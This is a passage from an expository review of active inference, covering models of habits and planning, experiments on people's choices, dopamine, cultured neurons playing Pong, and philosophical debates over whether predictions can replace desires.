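*Balancing control* (Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues, 2019) builds a model of habits on this idea. The habit is the prior in Bayes' rule and planning supplies the likelihood, so the agent needs no separate module to decide which is in charge. The agent also learns a separate habit for each context. The model represents reward with a dummy variable, as control as inference does, so it borrows from both theories.

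In their main task, the agent chooses between two levers for 200 trials. One lever pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and after 100 trials the two swap without warning. The researchers varied the agent's *habitual tendency* by changing how many counts each policy starts with. Eight presses of the same lever give it a 0.9 share of the counts if both levers start at 1, but only a 0.52 share if both start at 100. (The model averages the logarithm of the prior over the agent's uncertainty about it, which makes habits built on few counts even stronger. Counts of 9 and 1 would give odds of 15 to 1.)

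In example runs before the swap, the strong habit learner chose the better lever in 94% of trials and the weak one in 80%. After the swap, the strong learner took 16 trials to switch levers and the weak one took 7. Longer training made habits harder to break, and strong learners that had trained for 1,000 trials or more failed to switch within the next 100. Less reliable rewards also delayed the switch. When an agent returned to a context it already knew, it recovered its old habit within about three trials, whereas it had needed about 40 to learn the payouts the first time.

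The results for devalued rewards are weaker. The strongest habits lasted about 4 trials after 100 trials of training, and up to 8 after 500 or more. The levers' payouts swapped at the moment of devaluation, so the agent earned more by switching. In the usual laboratory test no food arrives, which makes the simulation an easier test of flexibility than the one animals face. Each trial requires only one step of planning, so the task is a poor test of whether a habit can compete with a long chain of predictions.

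Unlike model-free reinforcement learning, these habits store no values. Suppose the ill rat turns left anyway and finds worthless cheese. Q-learning lowers its value for left, but counting adds one to left. *Everything is connected*, which uses the same rule in a model of delusions, notes that a habit can strengthen with every repetition whether or not the agent prefers the result. Value affects the counts only indirectly, through planning, which helped choose the policies the agent counted.

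Schwöbel and colleagues see this as an advantage. They cite experiments in which model-free reinforcement learning failed to capture known properties of habits, and an earlier proposal that habits come from repetition alone. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, makes a similar argument. If they are right, the habit prior may be a good model of habits, but it combines planning with repetition and leaves out model-free learning.

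Treating the counts as evidence also causes a problem. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer if the prior reflects information about which policy is best, but the counts record what the agent has done, and the habit itself influenced those choices. The agent can therefore mistake its own bias for evidence that a policy is good. Suppose two levers are equally good and each starts with one count. Under the simple counting rule, the agent's share of left presses will settle somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the agent ends up with a lasting preference it has no reason for.

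### Storing the results of planning

The agent built by Schwöbel and colleagues plans on every trial, even when its habit decides the outcome. The model explains why habits are inflexible but not how they save computation, which is the usual reason for having them. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) start from that saving in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*. As long as the environment's rules and the agent's preferences stay the same, the expected free energy of a policy from a given state doesn't change, so the agent can store the result of planning and reuse it.

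Their agent stores the probability of each policy in each state. Whenever it plans, it moves the stored probability towards the newly computed one, using an update with the same form as Q-learning. The error is the difference between the two, so it contains no reward. If a stored policy has a probability above 0.9, the agent follows it without further planning.

Maisto and colleagues tested three versions of the agent in a maze with ten locations, four of which could hold food. The agent chose among 17 policies. One location was correct for the first 20 trials and another for the next 20, and the correct location held food with 95% probability on each trial. The results are averages over 100 runs.

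| When the agent consults its stored probabilities | What it computes first | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| before the trial begins | nothing | 5.4 milliseconds |
| while looking one step ahead | its present state and possible next states | 6.0 milliseconds |
| while evaluating a policy | the states along the policy, until a stored probability is high enough | 8.3 milliseconds |

In the fastest version, the agent began relying on stored policies around trial 5. After the food moved, it kept going to the old place for a few trials, until the missing food made it unsure of the context. It then planned again, and by about trial 30 it had a new habit. In the version that looked one step ahead, habit took over the last turn first, then the turn before it, so the agent could start a trial by planning and finish it by habit.

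The fastest version would keep making mistakes if the food moved often, even if a cue announced each move. Maisto and colleagues compare it to someone who hears that the coffee machine is broken and tries to use it anyway. The other two check the context first, but they can settle for a small reward nearby instead of a larger one further away. All three explore too little, because the stored numbers don't keep up with changes in what the agent could learn.

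Maisto and colleagues also call these habits value-free, but that seems less accurate here than for habits learned by counting. The stored probabilities are a softmax of the policies' scores, so the difference between two scores can be recovered from the ratio of their probabilities. With a precision of 1, stored probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 mean that one policy scored 2.2 nats better than the other. The stored probabilities resemble the policies that many model-free methods learn, but they come from a planner instead of trial and error.

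The method assumes fixed preferences, and only the food's location changes in the simulations. If an agent like the fastest version stopped liking the food, it could keep eating it indefinitely. Finding the food where it expected would give it no reason to doubt the context, so it would never plan again. The Q-learning rat, by contrast, corrects itself after one bad meal.

The model by Schwöbel and colleagues needs no separate arbiter between habit and planning, but it plans on every trial. Maisto and colleagues let the agent skip planning when it can rely on memory, which requires a threshold, set by hand, for when to do so.

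### A fast guess and a slow correction

Tschantz and colleagues draw on a distinction between two ways of approximating a posterior. *Iterative inference* works on one situation at a time, adjusting an approximate answer step by step until it fits. *Amortised inference* trains a function, usually a neural network, to go directly from a situation to an answer, so the computation spent on training is shared across every later use. It is like learning the multiplication tables instead of working out each product on paper.

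Control as inference approximates the posterior distribution over actions, given that every step was optimal. A planner approximates this posterior iteratively, by improving a sequence of actions for the current state. A model-free learner amortises the inference by training a policy on past experience. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) extends the scheme to classical control theory, which it describes as iterative inference of a rule instead of a sequence of actions.

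The two methods then share Levine's objective, reward plus entropy, and they can work on the same problem one after the other. At each step, the hybrid agent goes through the following procedure:

1. A network trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used model-free method, proposes an action for the present state, with a mean and a variance.
2. A learned model of the environment predicts the next state, and the network proposes an action for that state, until the agent has a plan several steps long.
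3. The planner samples action sequences around this proposal, predicts how much reward each would earn, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.
4. The agent carries out the first action and starts again from the new state.

The network's variance determines how much its first guess counts. Suppose both estimates are Gaussian, the network's first guess is a steering angle of 0, and planning alone gives an angle of 1 with a variance of 1. If the network's variance is also 1, Bayes' rule combines the two into an angle of 0.5. If training has reduced the network's variance to 0.01, the combined angle is about 0.01. Habit therefore takes over gradually as the network's variance falls, with no threshold.

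Tschantz and colleagues first tried the method on a small task in which a point has to pass through a gap in a wall to reach a goal. Early in training, the network's guesses were very uncertain and the planner determined the route. By the end, the planner hardly changed the guesses. They suggest that the agent could then stop planning once the network is confident enough. This would save computation but bring back a confidence threshold.

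They also tested it on Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark in which a simulated two-legged body has to run. The hybrid learned from less experience and reached a higher final score than either the model-free learner or the planner alone. But the planner scored lower than in earlier work, which the researchers attribute to using fewer parameters. They argue that the comparison still shows the benefit of combining the methods, because the hybrid contains the same planner. The comparison shows that a good first guess can help a weak planner, but not that the hybrid would beat a strong one.

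The planner rejects hundreds of bad actions before it carries out a good one, so the network saw almost only good actions and didn't learn what made the others bad. Tschantz and colleagues solved this by also training the network on the sequences the planner imagined, a step they found crucial. Dyna likewise trains a model-free learner on imagined experience. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, already used a network's proposals to start its search. The inference view gives these familiar methods a single objective.

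Later work combines the two kinds of control in one network. *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) presents a model that chooses actions using an internal variable. For habitual behaviour, the model draws this variable from a prior learned by reinforcement learning. For goal-directed behaviour, it draws the variable from a posterior found by minimising free energy for a desired future observation. The model was tested in a navigation task with camera images and continuous movements. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) calls the variable an intention and explains that the same function turns it into action in both cases. Habits in this model contain what the agent learned from reward, unlike habits based on counts.

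The free energy of such a model includes a penalty for the divergence from the prior (the habit) to the posterior (the result of planning). If planning chooses left with probability 0.9 and the habit does so with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.368. Training that moves the habit to 0.8 reduces it to 0.037, so minimising free energy trains the habit to imitate the planner. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) uses this penalty to train a fast policy alongside a diffusion planner, which is slow because it generates plans by removing noise in many small steps.

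### Does Bayes' rule weigh them correctly?

The inference view mainly adds a rule for dividing control between habit and planning. The idea behind the rule is older, and Tschantz and colleagues cite a 2005 proposal that the two systems compete in the brain according to how uncertain each one is. Bayes' rule turns that proposal into a calculation, but the calculation is correct only if the habit and planning terms both describe uncertainty about which action is best.

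This condition often fails in the published models. Counts measure how often an agent has done something. In the lever task, habit has more influence when rewards are less reliable, partly because the expected payouts of the levers are then closer together. An agent that knew for certain that one lever pays 60% of the time and the other 40% would still rely on its habit more than if the payouts were 90% and 10%. The choice between levers matters less at 60% and 40%, but the agent is just as sure of the facts.

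Hybrid control has a related problem. The spread of a soft policy depends on the temperature and on how close the action values are, as well as on how well the network has learned. O'Donoghue and colleagues raised this objection against control as inference in general. A network can also remain confident after the environment has changed, when planning should take over. Tschantz and colleagues expect the balance to adapt in such cases and mention preliminary experiments that support this.

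Friston and colleagues prefer to divide control into belief-based and belief-free kinds rather than model-based and model-free. They show that dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation with a known model, is a special case of their scheme when the agent can see the true state and cares only about expected reward. In the T-maze, dynamic programming produces a policy of going straight to the food in each context, which is useless to an agent that doesn't know the context. But they acknowledge that a planner that works with belief states avoids this problem, though it needs a lot of computation.

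They also conclude that no model-free scheme can learn independently of planning. That is true of their agent, whose habit copies what it did while planning, but not of learning algorithms in general, because Q-learning works without a planner. The conclusion therefore has to be a hypothesis about animals. The rival hypothesis, which Maisto and colleagues describe as common in the literature, is that the brain runs model-based and model-free learning in parallel.

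We can't decide between the two from the simulations, because different processes produce the same behaviour. When Friston and colleagues switched the habit off and moved the food after 32 trials, their agent still went to the wrong arm for 4 trials because it was confident that the food hadn't moved. An observer could easily have taken this for a habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), which simulates daily human behaviour in 3D environments, makes the general point that an action can come from habit, a goal or both, so behaviour alone rarely reveals its source.

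Evidence about brain circuits is also hard to interpret. Maisto and colleagues cite the common view that habits engage the dorsolateral part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while deliberation engages the dorsomedial part. Separate circuits would count against a single mechanism but would be compatible with a single algorithm, since one circuit could store the prior while the other computed the likelihood.

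The theories make different predictions about an action that an animal keeps repeating without reward. If habits come from counting repetitions, the habit should grow stronger. If they come from Q-learning, it should weaken each time the action goes unrewarded. If they come from stored plans, no habit should form unless planning first selected the action.

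## Tests on people, brains and cultured neurons

Simulated agents favour uncertain outcomes and give up reward for information because their designers built them to. To find out whether people do the same, researchers compare active inference with a rival model on the same choices. There are still few such comparisons, and most reuse tasks that psychologists designed for other purposes.

### The two-step task

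Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the *two-step task* in 2011 to separate model-free from model-based control in people. On each trial the participant chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each of which may pay out. The chances of a payout drift during the session, so the participant has to keep learning.

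Suppose someone chooses A, happens to land on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner credits A and chooses it again. A model-based learner values the blue screen more and switches to B, which leads there more often. The table shows which option each learner becomes more likely to choose next.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common screen, win | A | A |
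| Rare screen, win | A | B |
| Common screen, no win | B | B |
| Rare screen, no win | B | A |

The standard *hybrid* model runs both a model-based and a model-free learner and gives each person a weight for how much each one counts. The separation is imperfect. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that some model-free strategies can look model-based in versions of the task.

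In *Active inference and the two-step task*, Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022) fitted the hybrid model and a family of active inference models to four public datasets. In the active inference models, a person holds a probability distribution over the chance of winning with each option and scores options by expected free energy. For each person, the researchers estimated the strength of the preference for winning, λ, which is half the difference between the log preferences for winning and not winning.

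As in the boiler example, weaker preferences make information matter more. If someone has never tried an option and considers every probability of winning equally likely, trying it once gives 0.193 nats of information about that probability. After nine wins and nine losses, another try gives 0.024. That difference in information is worth as much as 17 extra percentage points of winning probability when preferences are weak (λ = 0.5), but less than three when they are strong (λ = 3).

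Gijsen and colleagues scored the models with two standard measures, AIC and BIC. Both scores improve when a model makes the observed choices more probable, and both include a penalty for each adjustable parameter. With 200 trials, the penalty per parameter is about 5.3 points for BIC and 2 for AIC. The last two columns give the estimated share of people whom active inference described better than the hybrid did.

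| Dataset | Participants | Share by AIC | Share by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

In the Shock study, participants tried to avoid electric shocks to themselves or a stranger. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree on the larger datasets because the extra parameters of active inference didn't improve the fit enough. But active inference did better on the stricter measure, which seems to contradict their explanation.

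Active inference clearly performed best in the two small datasets, where da Silva and Hare had given participants an intuitive story explaining why each choice led to its outcome. Those participants behaved in a more model-based way. The more strongly someone's choices showed the model-based pattern, the better active inference did against the hybrid, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63. The correlations with λ were weaker, at −0.35 and −0.45, and only the second was statistically significant.

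So the advantage probably comes less from curiosity than from how the models learn. The hybrid stores a single number for each option, whereas the active inference model stores a distribution and lets beliefs about untried options fade. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that this difference prevents a direct comparison of the two choice rules.

The published rule for the first choice is also odd because it adds up the scores of both options on a screen, while the hybrid's model-based part takes the better one. As far as reward goes, the active inference model therefore treats a screen with reward chances of 0.75 and 0.25 the same as one with two chances of 0.5, although someone who knew the chances would always pick the 0.75 option. The same failure to react to what one finds also hurt planners with fixed sequences of actions. If the model fits well despite this, its rule for choosing is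 unlikely to be the reason.

People showed some signs of curiosity. In the two small datasets, those who had reached a screen by its common route tended to try the other first option two or three trials later, whether or not they had won. Participants in the original studies described deliberately visiting one screen several times before aiming for the other. The hybrid model didn't reproduce this switching, and active inference reproduced it only faintly. About half of all participants had a λ low enough for information to affect their choices, but even simulations of these people didn't fully reproduce the switching.

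The task is poorly suited to detecting curiosity, because people learn only about the option they choose and mostly choose the one they expect to be rewarded for. Gijsen and colleagues cite a bandit study by Horvath and colleagues that separated reward from information by hiding the reward on some trials. In that study, people were sensitive to expected information gain.

### Lotteries for snacks

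Active inference also predicts a preference for uncertain outcomes, like that of the agent that chose the door with a 0.8 chance of warmth over the sure one. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* with 20 students who had agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers used only the six in the middle of the ranking, so that nobody played for a favourite or a snack they disliked.

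On each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries of one to four different snacks, with each snack in a lottery equally likely to be the prize. At the end the student received a snack from one of the chosen lotteries. Outcome entropy ranged from zero for a lottery with one snack to ln 4, or 1.386 nats, for a lottery with four. In half the trials the lotteries had similar expected value but different numbers of snacks.

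Schwartenbeck and colleagues first predicted each student's choices from the differences between the options in expected value, variance of value, and entropy. All 20 students tended to choose options with higher expected value. Sixteen also tended to choose options with higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, while three significantly avoided it. A model that included entropy performed better than one without it.

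They then compared an active inference model with an otherwise identical expected utility model without the entropy term. With both models, they estimated each student's snack preferences from the student's choices. These estimates correlated at 0.90 with the ratings the students gave after the experiment.

| Precision | Active inference, total score | Expected utility, total score |
|---|---|---|
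| estimated for each person | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| the same for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

Scores closer to zero are better. Active inference did better overall only when the researchers estimated each person's precision separately, and one student accounts for about two thirds of that lead. Still, it described 15 of the 20 students better, and the researchers based their main conclusion on a method that is less sensitive to outliers. Seven students' estimates were at the highest or lowest precision allowed, which suggests that the range was too narrow for them.

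Schwartenbeck and colleagues also looked at trials where the fitted active inference model clearly favoured one lottery and the utility model didn't. People chose that lottery on 75% of these trials. But the researchers had fitted the models to the same choices, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones.

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours instead of snacks, and then saw one colour from the chosen set on the screen. They preferred sets with more colours. This fits active inference, but people may also just enjoy variety. The study can't separate these explanations because entropy always increased with the number of items on display. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a taste for entropy, but argue that active inference requires this taste, whereas a utility theorist has to add it.

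That is true of the version they tested, but *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) analyses another, in which the agent's own forecast replaces a separate preference distribution. Such an agent avoids variable outcomes unless they are informative. A preference for the smaller lottery among the students could therefore also have counted as evidence for some form of the theory.

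### What a fitted preference can show

The experiments so far treat prior preferences as free parameters and estimate them from behaviour. Gershman points out that if a theorist may choose prior probabilities to match utilities, planning as inference becomes Bayesian decision theory in different notation, with an agent maximising expected utility under its beliefs. The theory can then make different predictions only if the inference is approximate or if it specifies how the brain does the calculation.

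The two-step models show how this works. If an option pays with probability p and offers information gain I, the score that goes into the softmax is

−γG = 2γλp + γI + constant

where γ is the precision. The fitted model therefore has one weight for reward, 2γλ, and one for information, γ. A person with γ = 4 and λ = 0.5 has a weight of 4 for each, and a person with γ = 1 and λ = 2 has 4 for reward and 1 for information. A reinforcement learner with the same beliefs and an adjustable bonus for information has the same two weights and would make identical choices.

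The theory's equal weighting, nat for nat, therefore doesn't restrict the data once the researcher fits the preferences, because changing λ can produce any ratio between the two weights. In the snack experiment, too, precision determined the weight on entropy, and the lead disappeared when everyone had to have the same precision.

Fitting a model can still show that an entropy or information term improves predictions, and it can measure how people differ. Researchers have fitted such models to people with substance use disorders, and Gijsen and colleagues report that the parameters correlate over time and may help to predict later symptoms. These results don't show whether the fitted number is an expectation or a utility. To test that, a researcher would need to measure people's preferences separately, fix the exchange rate in advance, and then predict choices in a new task.

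Parameters also need to be recoverable. Gijsen and colleagues simulated choices with known values of λ, then estimated λ from those choices. The true and recovered values correlated at 0.85 with the Magic Carpet parameters and 0.74 with the Spaceship ones, but the method often underestimated high values. Changes in λ above about 3 barely affect behaviour.

### Urns and bandits

Two other tasks often appear in lists of applications of active inference, but those studies used simulated players rather than people. In one of them, the urn task, a player draws beads one at a time and decides when to stop and say which of two urns they came from. If one urn is 80% red and the other 80% green, two red beads in a row already give odds of 16 to 1 for the red urn, which raises the question of why some people stop early and others keep drawing. FitzGerald, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2015) showed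 that the precision of an agent's beliefs about policies affects how many beads it draws. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes the work as an illustration of how evidence builds up before a decision.

A newer simulation, *Embodied decisions as active inference*, gives the agent an arm with three joints. Fifteen cues appear one after another on the left or the right, and the agent has to reach for the side it predicts will get more of them. It can start moving before the last cue, so its movements reflect a decision still in progress. An experimenter could compare those movements with the paths of people's hands.

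A *bandit* problem is a choice between options with unknown payouts, like the two levers in the habit simulations. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) compared an active inference algorithm with two leading bandit algorithms. The active inference algorithm did substantially better when the payouts switched from time to time, but it was inefficient in the long run when they stayed the same. "Empirical" in the title refers to the performance of algorithms, so the study is evidence about where an information term is useful. Gijsen and colleagues took their formula for preferences from this paper.

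### Dopamine as precision

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an animal gets more reward than expected, and less when it gets less than expected. The standard interpretation is that they signal this difference, the reward prediction error. Friston and his colleagues propose that they signal precision, the agent's confidence in its policies.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested this in another 2015 study, *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*. Participants in a brain scanner could accept a low offer or wait for a higher one, at the risk of losing everything. An active inference model described their choices better than a utility model, and its trial-by-trial estimates of precision predicted midbrain activity.

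It's hard to distinguish the two interpretations with such a design, because of how the model calculates precision. In the versions from around 2015, the expected precision is

γ = α / (β + average G)

where α and β are constants and the average runs over the policies that the agent expects to follow. With α = 4 and β = 1, an average G of 1.0 gives a precision of 2. If a high offer arrives and the average G falls to 0.2, precision rises to 3.3. But the offer is also better than expected, so the reward prediction error is positive as well. When the offer is withdrawn, both signals fall.

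Precision is informally described as confidence, which suggests a sharper test. Suppose someone can open either of two doors, each worth 2, and then learns that one is now worth 1 and the other nothing. The reward prediction error is negative, but it is now obvious which door to choose. If dopamine signalled confidence in the choice, it should rise. The formula instead predicts that precision falls, because the average G has got worse.

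The formula and the reward prediction error give different results when an event changes how much the agent can expect to learn but not how much reward it expects. G includes information gain, so precision would change even though an ordinary reward prediction error would be zero. But a reinforcement learning model that treats information as rewarding would also predict a response, for the same reason that it could imitate active inference in the two-step task. Brain scanners make the test harder still because they record slow changes in blood oxygen around many neurons, not dopamine itself.

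### Neurons that play Pong

The participants in the experiments on people already had their own preferences. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tried to shape the behaviour of cultured neurons using only predictability. They grew layers of cortical neurons, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on electrode arrays and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture according to the ball's position, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down.

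If the paddle hit the ball, the culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation across all electrodes. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The free-energy principle implies that the neurons should reorganise their activity to avoid unpredictable input, which they could do only by hitting the ball.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes, 239 of them with 20 cultures that played the game. The controls were electrode arrays with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a computer simulation driven by random noise. Only the playing cultures improved between the first five minutes and the rest of the session, when they had longer rallies than every control group. The human cells started worse than the controls without cells and the simulation,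 so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The learning didn't reliably carry over from one day to the next.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the regular and unpredictable stimulation as before. Others got silence in place of both, and the game restarted at random after a miss. A third group got no feedback, and the ball bounced back after a miss without interrupting the game. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over time, though those with silence did better than those with no feedback.

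These results show that the consequences of a culture's activity matter, since stimulation from the ball alone wasn't enough for learning. The role of surprise is less clear. Silence is about as predictable as input can be, so one might expect a culture that minimizes surprise to seek it out, as in the dark-room objection to the free-energy principle. Kagan and colleagues reply that the random restart still makes a miss less predictable than a hit. They also measured the entropy of the neurons' own activity as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence, which produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues describe the findings as supportive but not conclusive.

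The feedback after hits and misses also differed in rate and duration, as well as predictability. A hit brought a regular burst lasting a tenth of a second at 100 pulses a second, while a miss brought four seconds of random stimulation at 5 pulses a second. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular burst may stabilise connections between neurons and the random stimulation may destabilise them, an explanation that needs no beliefs about the world. If the signals were swapped and a culture learned to miss the ball, that would show that the signals control learning. Showing that predictability controls it would require signals matched in rate and duration.

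The title's claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience" drew more criticism than the experiment. Kagan and colleagues use a formal definition of sentience, "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learns a household's routine might satisfy that definition. Most readers take the word to mean a capacity to feel, and the rally lengths are not evidence of that. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists led by Fuat Balcı published a reply disputing the claims of intelligence and sentience. The wording also matters outside neuroscience. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the system, discusses "silicon sentience" as a challenge.

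### Predicting what a culture will learn

Kagan and colleagues predicted only the direction of learning. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tried to predict how much each culture would learn and how fast. They acknowledge the complaint that the free-energy principle can describe any data, and conclude that describing data can't validate it. So they estimated a model from the start of an experiment and used it to predict the rest.

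Researchers stimulated cultured rat cortical neurons through 32 electrodes. Two hidden sources, each randomly on or off, determined the pattern of stimulation. Half the electrodes copied the first source with a probability of 75% and the second with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The task was a simple version of following two voices at a noisy party. Each session presented 256 patterns, one per second, and each culture had 100 sessions. Some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning reduced the effect.

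*In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had already compared the responses of such cultures with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The new work relies on a mathematical result that the cost function of a standard type of neural network has the same form as variational free energy. The network's activity corresponds to its beliefs about the sources, its connection strengths correspond to its beliefs about how the sources produce the stimulation, and its firing thresholds correspond to its prior beliefs about how often each source is on.

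Isomura and colleagues estimated these quantities from the first 10 sessions and let the model minimise free energy from there, without further data. In 30 experiments, its connection strengths stayed within 4% of the estimated ones, by a measure based on squared error, up to the last session. It also predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. A drug that made the neurons more excitable and one that made them less excitable both impaired the cultures' learning. Giving the model the false prior belief that sources were usually on or usually off also impaired its learning.

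*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational inference. It is better evidence than a fit to choices already made, because the prediction could have failed. But the observed connection strengths were estimated with the same network model, not measured at the synapses. Each session also repeated the same sequence of patterns, which makes later responses easier to predict. The comparison doesn't include a rival learning rule, and one that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together while keeping overall activity stable might do about as well.

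The cultures in this experiment also had no actions to choose and no goals. The model used to describe them contains beliefs about hidden sources but no prior preferences or expected free energy, so its success supports the account of perception and learning but does not test the account of action. Isomura and colleagues say that their method could be applied to brain activity in living animals and to behaviour if researchers record the learning continuously. For active inference, that would mean estimating an animal's preferences from its early choices and then predicting its later choices without adjusting those preferences.

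## Whether predictions can replace desires

An animal looking for food seems to want something, unlike the cultures that Isomura and colleagues stimulated. Active inference represents this want as a prior expectation, and some of its advocates conclude that brains contain no desires, only predictions. Philosophers mostly discuss this conclusion as part of *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy that predicts its input and reduces prediction error. Active inference is that theory's account of action.

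### The desert landscape

In 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark described the view that predictions can replace desires as a *desert landscape*, in which the mind has no goals or reward signals as such, only a generative model, its predictions, and the precision of those predictions. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later.

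Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that Friston has, at least sometimes, endorsed the view that predictions can replace desires, while Clark resisted it. In 2015 Friston and two colleagues wrote that desired outcomes are simply the ones an agent believes in advance that it will obtain. If so, a complete science of behaviour could drop the word "desire".

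Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire*, argues that desires exist but consist of webs of prior beliefs, some of which can cause action. Similarly, saying that water is H₂O does not deny that water exists. But this position is easy to confuse with the view that desires do not exist. *Controlled Optimism*, a letter by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, finds "no essential difference" between goals or desires on the one hand and beliefs or predictions on the other.

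Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, notes that Clark compares high-level predictions to what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe and instruct at once and so could do the jobs of both a belief and a desire. When a shop manager announces "we close at six", customers learn a fact and the staff learn what to do. Dewhurst adds that everyday beliefs don't fit the theory neatly either. People usually talk as if someone either believes that it's raining or doesn't, whereas a predictive brain assigns a probability to rain, and many of its predictions concern edges and patches of light. He concludes that scientists may have to revise their use of "belief" and "desire", but that nobody has to give up the everyday use.

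Friston and Clark both deny that action requires desires that don't reduce to beliefs, so their views conflict with the Humean theory of motivation.

### The dark room

Friston gave two answers to the dark-room objection to minimising surprise. One was that a person who stayed in the room would become dehydrated. The other was that people don't expect to spend their lives in such rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020).

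Hunger would not necessarily drive the occupant out. Sun and Firestone cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who pointed out that someone lying in the dark could predict that their hunger would get worse until they died. Suppose two agents have been in the room for three days without food. One has learned what such rooms are like and expects hunger with a probability of 0.99, so its surprise at feeling hungry is 0.01 nats. The other has a fixed expectation of being fed and gives hunger a probability of only 0.01, so its surprise is 4.6 nats. Only the second agent has a reason to leave, and it has that reason because its forecast is wrong.

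Van de Cruys and colleagues accept this and call such forecasts optimistic. They argue that optimism is useful because some good outcomes happen only to agents who expected them. Their evidence includes the placebo effect, in which a confident expectation of pain relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the size of the change varies when experimenters alter the patient's confidence. They also suggest that people with depression may be both more realistic and less motivated. The placebo findings show that expectations can change the body without deliberate action, but not that wanting relief is the same as expecting it, since a patient can want relief badly and expect none.

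Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply by imagining a dark room with a drip that supplies the right nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent whose fixed predictions concern only its body should be happy to stay there forever, but most people would still want to leave. The theorist can add optimistic fixed predictions about seeing friends and going for walks. But what makes a prediction optimistic, they ask, except that it matches what the person wants? Most people would find it optimistic to predict a feast, while an ascetic would find it optimistic to predict a day of solitary meditation.

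A defender could answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that "optimistic" is only a label and that the model contains only high-precision predictions. But the list of those predictions would have to match the list of things the person wants, and the theorist could write it only by finding out what the person wants. Sun and Firestone compare this with B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as an explanation that could fit any behaviour.

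Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, use curiosity to explain why an agent would leave a dark room. Leaving raises prediction error for a while, but an agent that minimises expected free energy (G) over a long period seeks information, and a dark room offers none. Suppose the agent distinguishes four observations (darkness, company, food and rain) and prefers all four equally. In the room it will certainly observe darkness, so G is ln 4, or 1.386. Outside, all four are equally probable and the agent can always tell which one it has met, so G is 0 and the agent leaves.

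If darkness instead has a preference of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, G is 0.03 in the room and 2.08 outside, so the agent stays, although it would learn just as much outside as before. Curiosity therefore gets an agent out of the room only if its preferences allow it, and we still have to explain what preferences are.

Sun and Firestone doubt that curiosity explains enough of human behaviour. People replay a favourite song that they know by heart, and terminally ill people take the trip they always dreamed of, when better predictions can be of little further use to them. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster riding in detail. They think it should prove useful through testable models of simpler things, such as eye movements.

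Klein's objections go beyond the dark room. Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want* that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. Klein (2020) adds a problem about time in *Predictive Processing*. In the standard version of the theory, each level of the brain passes up only its prediction error, which is supposed to save capacity. But correcting guesses takes time, and an animal needs an answer quickly when a lion is approaching.

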